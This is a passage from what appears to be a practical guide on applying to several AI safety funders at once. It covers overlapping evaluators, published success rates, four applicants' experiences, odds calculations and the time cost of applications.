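Lightcone has dropped two of the SFF rules that caused trouble. Evaluators can ignore applications outside their field, and applicants don't need an early grant to enter a round. It is hard to judge whether this works better, because by 1 November Lightcone had published no results from its first round, only an expected total of about $45 million on its website. The funders had apparently made their decisions, since the prediction-market site Manifold Markets announced a $275,000 grant from them that day.

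The second round closes in mid-December, but Lightcone's cutoff for applications is three weeks earlier, so an application sent in December will probably go into the third round. Habryka hopes to hold monthly rounds from early 2027, which would cut the average wait to two or three weeks.

### When two funders are not two chances

Many of the same people fund or evaluate for several of these programmes. The table lists some of the main links as of 1 November 2026, though the Speculator roles come from a list dated February 2025 and the Lightcone amounts are tentative figures from its launch.

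| Person | SFF | Lightcone Commons | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | Funds the main round and Speculation Grants | Funder: $10 million, if others matched it | |
| Dustin Moskovitz | Funds the main round | Funder: about $5 million | A main donor to Coefficient Giving |
| Lowe Lundin | | Evaluator | Head of TAIF |
| Caleb Parikh | | Evaluator | Former head of the LTFF, adviser to TAIF |
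| Oliver Habryka | Speculator | Founder and evaluator | Former LTFF manager |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | Evaluator and Speculator | Evaluator | |

Three more of Lightcone's 15 evaluators, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, were also on SFF's list of Speculators. Another, Scott Alexander, was an evaluator in SFF's 2024 round.

If a proposal has a 20% chance with each of two funders who judge it independently, the chance of at least one yes is 1 − 0.8², or 36%. If the two always agree, the chance stays at 20%. SFF and Lightcone fall somewhere in between, as do TAIF and Lightcone. A shared evaluator matters most after a rejection, because the same person may reject the proposal again for the same reason. After a success, a shared donor matters more, because someone who has funded a project through SFF has less reason to fund it again through Lightcone.

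The links also raise a fairness problem. Lightcone waived its fees on the LTFF's money to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, since Habryka had a role in both. A commenter on the LTFF's announcement approved of the waiver but was more concerned about bias in who gets the money, because in such a small field many grantees will be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. Lightcone's evaluators can also recommend people who never applied, which helps people they already know.

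An applicant with no contacts should therefore include some funders outside this circle. GTR, for example, has its own donor, and BlueDot runs its own grant programmes, though it gets some of its money from Coefficient Giving. The Falcon Fund's Marcus Abramovitch is not one of Lightcone's evaluators.

### Writing for several readers at once

Because the circle of AI safety funders is small, one person may see two versions of the same proposal. The emphasis can differ, but the budget, the dates and the main claim should match. When one version changes, the applicant should update the others or tell the funders.

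Each version of the application should list the other applications still pending and any money already received, with amounts. Zach complained that SFF's evaluators paid too little attention to how long applicants' money would last and whether another funder would pay anyway. Applicants can make this information easy to find by putting it near the top.

It also helps to explain what a partial grant would pay for, since evaluators in the S-Process judge a project at different funding levels. The researcher who wants $60,000 for nine months could write that $20,000 would pay for three months and a pilot experiment, $40,000 for six months and a written-up result, and the full amount for a larger experiment as well. If they couldn't leave their job for less than $40,000, they should say that too, or they may be offered $15,000 they can't use.

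## What applicants report, and what several applications gain

Few people have written publicly about applying to AI safety funders, and hardly any have recorded what happened when they sent the same proposal to several. The four accounts below date from about 2020 to 2026, and none covers more than three funders. People are probably more likely to write about applications that went very well or very badly, so these accounts are examples of what can happen and can't show how often it does.

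### Four applicants

Terri Clark runs a small company in Cassopolis, Michigan, and wanted money for a local server with rules that let an AI refuse unethical requests and let people shut it down. Clark's *What I Learned About EA Funding by Trying to Get Some*, from April 2026, describes approaching Manifund, the Mozilla Foundation and SFF. Clark couldn't tell whether Manifund would act as a crowdfunding platform, a fiscal sponsor or both. After days of back-and-forth, Clark formed a company and applied to SFF as a business.

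SFF requires companies to have a bank account. An online bank turned Clark down, probably because the company was only days old and because of a co-founder's credit score. A local bank was still considering the documents when Clark wrote. Clark also lost hours filling in SFF's template for charities before learning that businesses need a different one.

Other parts went better. Liron Shapira, an evaluator in SFF's main round, had publicly offered to check applicants' descriptions, and told Clark that Clark's was too abstract. SFF lets applicants edit the form after submitting it, so Clark fixed the description before the deadline. Mozilla rejected Clark's application but explained in its email what the strongest applications had in common, and Clark used that to improve the SFF application. Clark published the essay about a week after applying, before SFF had decided.

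Most of Clark's trouble came from the question of legal form, which an individual can often avoid by applying to a different funder first. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends money to independent researchers only if they have an agreement with a fiscal sponsor before they apply. Lightcone Commons, which opened three months after Clark's application, can act as the sponsor itself.

*I'm leaving AI alignment* is an account from about 2020 by someone who had spent four years trying to become an independent researcher. Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, had paid for nine months of the work. The EA Foundation Fund and the LTFF then rejected applications for more funding. The researcher needed about $5,000 a month, knew of no other promising funder and no organisation that would hire a remote worker, and left the field.

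In late 2026 the same researcher could have tried at least five more funders, but that might not have been enough. By the researcher's account, the results weren't clearly good enough for Christiano to keep paying, and nobody who knew the work well could vouch for it to the two funds.

Jay Bailey, a software engineer, won an LTFF grant in 2022 to retrain for safety research. Bailey found the application "pretty painless". The fund suggested spending one to two hours on it, and Bailey later regretted spending longer to polish it. Choosing an amount was harder and took days. Bailey eventually offered the fund three options, 50%, 75% and 100% of a contractor's salary, and the fund chose 75%. Five months into the grant, Bailey had a place on a two-month research programme in Berkeley.

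AI Safety Support, a nonprofit that helped people enter the field, had advised Bailey on the plan and handled the paperwork. Its head, JJ Hepburn, closed it in 2023 when it ran out of money while waiting for an LTFF decision. A few days after announcing the closure, Hepburn learned that the LTFF had been short of money and would already have rejected a weaker application. The LTFF had put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that met its standard for funding, according to EA Funds' grant report *April 2023* (2023).

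The silence also hurt Hepburn's chances with another donor, who could have paid for a year of the nonprofit's work. A few weeks earlier, the donor had hesitated, assuming that the LTFF still hadn't decided because it had concerns about the project. If Hepburn had known about the shortage, one email explaining it might have reassured the donor. An applicant in the same position should ask the slow funder whether money is the reason for the delay, and pass the answer on to the other donor.

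Hepburn wanted better communication more than faster decisions. In *Uncommon career advice*, Hepburn argued that a decision that arrives after 35 days when the applicant expected 30 is worse than one that arrives after 85 when they expected 90. Average response times don't help much, because someone who is five days past the average still doesn't know whether to send a reminder. Hepburn advises choosing a date and withdrawing any application still undecided by then. That ends the uncertainty, but it gives up a chance of funding that the applicant could keep without losing anything. It seems better to choose a date for accepting other work, tell the funder, and leave the application in.

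After the closure, several people told Hepburn privately about their own bad experiences. Some had received grants more than once and still left their projects, or the field, because they didn't want to apply again. At least one had drafted a post about their experience but didn't feel comfortable publishing it. These reports suggest that many bad experiences are missing from the public accounts, but they don't show that such experiences are typical, since people with complaints had more reason to contact Hepburn.

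Large organisations want many funders so that they can survive losing one, whereas someone who needs $60,000 usually needs only one funder to say yes. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, secured more than $30 million in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). It named Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund as its main supporters.

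### How many applications succeed

Some funders publish how many applications they received. The table uses Manifund's figures for grantmaking.ai, Clark's for Mozilla, and the organisers' own for the other three. *Corrigibility Research Fund grantees round 1* (2026) covers a small fund for research on AI systems that cooperate with human correction. The writer Scott Alexander's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) covers a round open to projects of all kinds, including a new breed of corn and an algorithm for finding asteroids. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs the Alignment Project.

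| Round | Applications | Funded | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| grantmaking.ai, July 2026 | 581 | 33 | 5.7% |
| Corrigibility Research Fund, first round, 2026 | Over 100 | 8 | Under 8% |
| ACX Grants 2025 | 654 | 42 | 6.4% |
| Alignment Project, first round | Over 800 | 60 | Under 7.5% |
| Mozilla Foundation | Over 1,000 | 10 | Under 1% |

These rates all come from competitive rounds and may not hold for rolling programmes. Manifund's bulletin gives the number of grants for BlueDot and the Transformative AI Fund but not the number of applications, so an applicant can't work out a comparable rate from it.

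Many of the rejected applications were good. Reviewers for grantmaking.ai screened out 143 and endorsed 91. If all 33 winners had been endorsed, the other 58 endorsed applications got nothing. The round gave away its whole $1 million, in grants averaging $30,303. Its organisers said in a 14 August retrospective that they had "many ideas for the future", but by 1 November they had not announced a second round.

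The Corrigibility Research Fund had a similar shortage. Applicants asked for about $2.5 million and it awarded $132,000. Its manager listed nine runners-up, hoping someone else would fund them, and advised many unfunded applicants to resubmit to Lightcone Commons. Alexander also turned down ideas he considered great, sometimes because he lacked the money, and sometimes because he had a conflict of interest or couldn't evaluate them in enough depth. Applicants like these have the most to gain from trying another funder.

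### What SFF's "over 95%" means

Clark writes in an essay that SFF approves over 95% of people who apply for a Speculation Grant, and concludes that the real filter is whether people hear about SFF. This is an easy mistake, and it could lead someone to count on money that is far from certain.

SFF says that over 95% of the applications *evaluated in past rounds* had received a Speculation Grant. The percentage is high almost by design, because the grant guarantees entry to a round and applications rarely get in any other way. Suppose 1,000 people apply, 200 get a Speculation Grant, and evaluators add eight others to the round. Then 200 of the 208 evaluated applications, or 96%, have a Speculation Grant, but only 20% of the applicants got one.

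The figure therefore doesn't show how many requests fail. In SFF's 2026 main round, more than half of the applications that reached the evaluators succeeded. If SFF's overall success rate is similar to those in the table, most rejections happen before the evaluators see an application.

### What five applications do to the odds

At grantmaking.ai's rate of 33 in 581, one application has a 5.7% chance of a grant. With five independent funders at the same rate, the chance of at least one grant would be 1 − (548/581)⁵, or about 25%. Because some funders share evaluators, the real chance lies between 5.7% and 25%.

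The 25% is also too high for most people because the 5.7% is an average over proposals of very different quality. In *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications* (2026), the Corrigibility Research Fund's manager reported that about 75% of applications initially seemed not promising, 15% promising and 10% very promising. The next table uses those shares. Its chances of success with one funder are invented, but their average is about the same as grantmaking.ai's rate.

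| Proposal | Share of applications | Chance with one funder | Chance with five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not promising | 75% | 1% | 5% |
| Promising | 15% | 8% | 34% |
| Very promising | 10% | 37% | 90% |
| Average | | About 6% | About 18% |

The average chance rises only to 18%, even though the five funders here decide separately, because most of the benefit goes to good proposals. A weak proposal still fails 95% of the time. A very promising one has a 75% chance after three applications, so the applicant may not need all five.

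Reviewers probably also agree more about weak proposals than about good ones. The same manager had the AI model Claude Opus 5 give a second opinion on 93 applications. They disagreed about whether an application was promising in 21% of cases, but neither ever rated an application "very promising" when the other had dismissed it. This is weak evidence about human funders, because Claude was following the manager's written criteria and could see some of the manager's replies to applicants. The manager also pointed out that rating every application "Not Promising" would have produced more agreement.

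Unusual proposals benefit when funders disagree. Suppose four of five funders would never fund a certain project and the fifth would fund it half the time, but the applicant doesn't know which funder that is. Applying to one at random gives a 10% chance of funding, and applying to all five gives 50%. Novelty can help even with a single reader. The manager found that many corrigibility proposals resembled each other, and was most excited by the ones that didn't.

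A strong proposal from someone the funders know can also raise more money when more funders read it. *Reviewing AI safety regranting* describes a project by the researcher Jesse Hoogland to test whether a new approach to understanding AI models was worth pursuing. Four Manifund regrantors gave it a total of $143,200. One of them, Evan Hubinger, had mentored Hoogland at MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. The other three may have relied partly on Hubinger's opinion, so the four decisions weren't necessarily independent.

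Revising a weak proposal usually works better than sending it out again unchanged. Several of the corrigibility fund's eight grantees first submitted ideas that the manager more or less turned down. Jared Glover, who had founded a robotics company, proposed work that looked too much like what AI companies already do. He refined the plan after talking to the manager and received $20,000. Xuanyi Wang and Shuo Li Liu improved a marginal first submission and received a joint grant of $20,000.

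SFF changes its evaluators every round, so a second attempt there will probably get new readers, but that won't help much if the description is still too abstract. Lightcone Commons published a report on its first round in November 2026, and anyone resubmitting there would benefit from looking at what it funded before rewriting.

### What an application costs

Applications also use up research time. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Oh Laude-y!*, imagined a fellowship that pays one year's salary and attracts 300 applicants, each of whom spends a day applying. Together they would spend 300 days applying, more than the about 250 working days the fellowship pays for.

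The same calculation gives a better result for grantmaking.ai. At $60,000 for nine months, the round's $1 million pays for about 12.5 years of work. If each of the 581 applicants spent a day applying, they spent about 2.3 working years in total. If each spent a five-day week, they spent 11.6 years, nearly as much as the round paid for.

For one applicant, the round paid an average of about $1,700 per application. That is $170 an hour for an application that takes ten hours and $43 an hour for one that takes forty. Neither figure is profit, because an applicant who wins a grant still has to do the work it funds.

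The forms are often short. BlueDot's take 15 to 45 minutes, and Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* gives the time as "a few minutes". These times don't include working out a plan and a budget, which took Bailey days, or forming a company, which took up much of Clark's week. But applicants do most of that work only once. Someone might spend 20 hours on a first proposal and two hours adapting it for each additional funder.

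On those assumptions, an applicant who sends an unpromising proposal to five funders has about a 5% chance of a grant. Spending ten more hours sending it to five others raises the chance to about 10%. If the applicant had instead used those ten hours to make the proposal promising before sending it to the first five, the chance would have been 34%. Ten hours may not be enough for that, but even a much smaller improvement would help more than five more applications.

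Letting an AI write the extra versions saves time but can lower the odds of funding. The corrigibility fund's manager counts obviously AI-written text against applicants because it often means they lack motivation or can't see how bad the text is. The manager doesn't object to applicants consulting an AI if the result reads as if an expert wrote it.

### When a job or fellowship is the better application

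A grant makes the most sense for someone with a specific plan that no employer is likely to pay for. It also suits someone who can't move to where the jobs are. Living on grants brings expenses and paperwork that salaried employees rarely see. The researcher who left around 2020 had to pay for social insurance, do the accounts and taxes, and save for gaps between grants. Renewal isn't guaranteed either. Hepburn knew someone who worked for a year on a grant and was then rejected for a second year, which Hepburn compared to being fired by a person you have never met.

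Fellowships are a good first option for someone with little to show yet. The corrigibility fund's manager thinks that knowing who an applicant is is often more informative than the application, and regrets that this favours people who are already known. A fellowship provides a mentor and colleagues who can vouch for the applicant, as Hubinger could for Hoogland, and so improves their odds with every funder they approach afterwards.

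Fellowships and research jobs are also competitive, so it makes sense to apply for them at the same time as grants, using the same work samples and research plan. Bailey planned to look for a research job after the Berkeley programme and to ask for another grant only if that failed. An applicant who has heard the same criticism from two or three funders should probably spend the next ten hours on a job or fellowship application, unless they can see how to fix the proposal.
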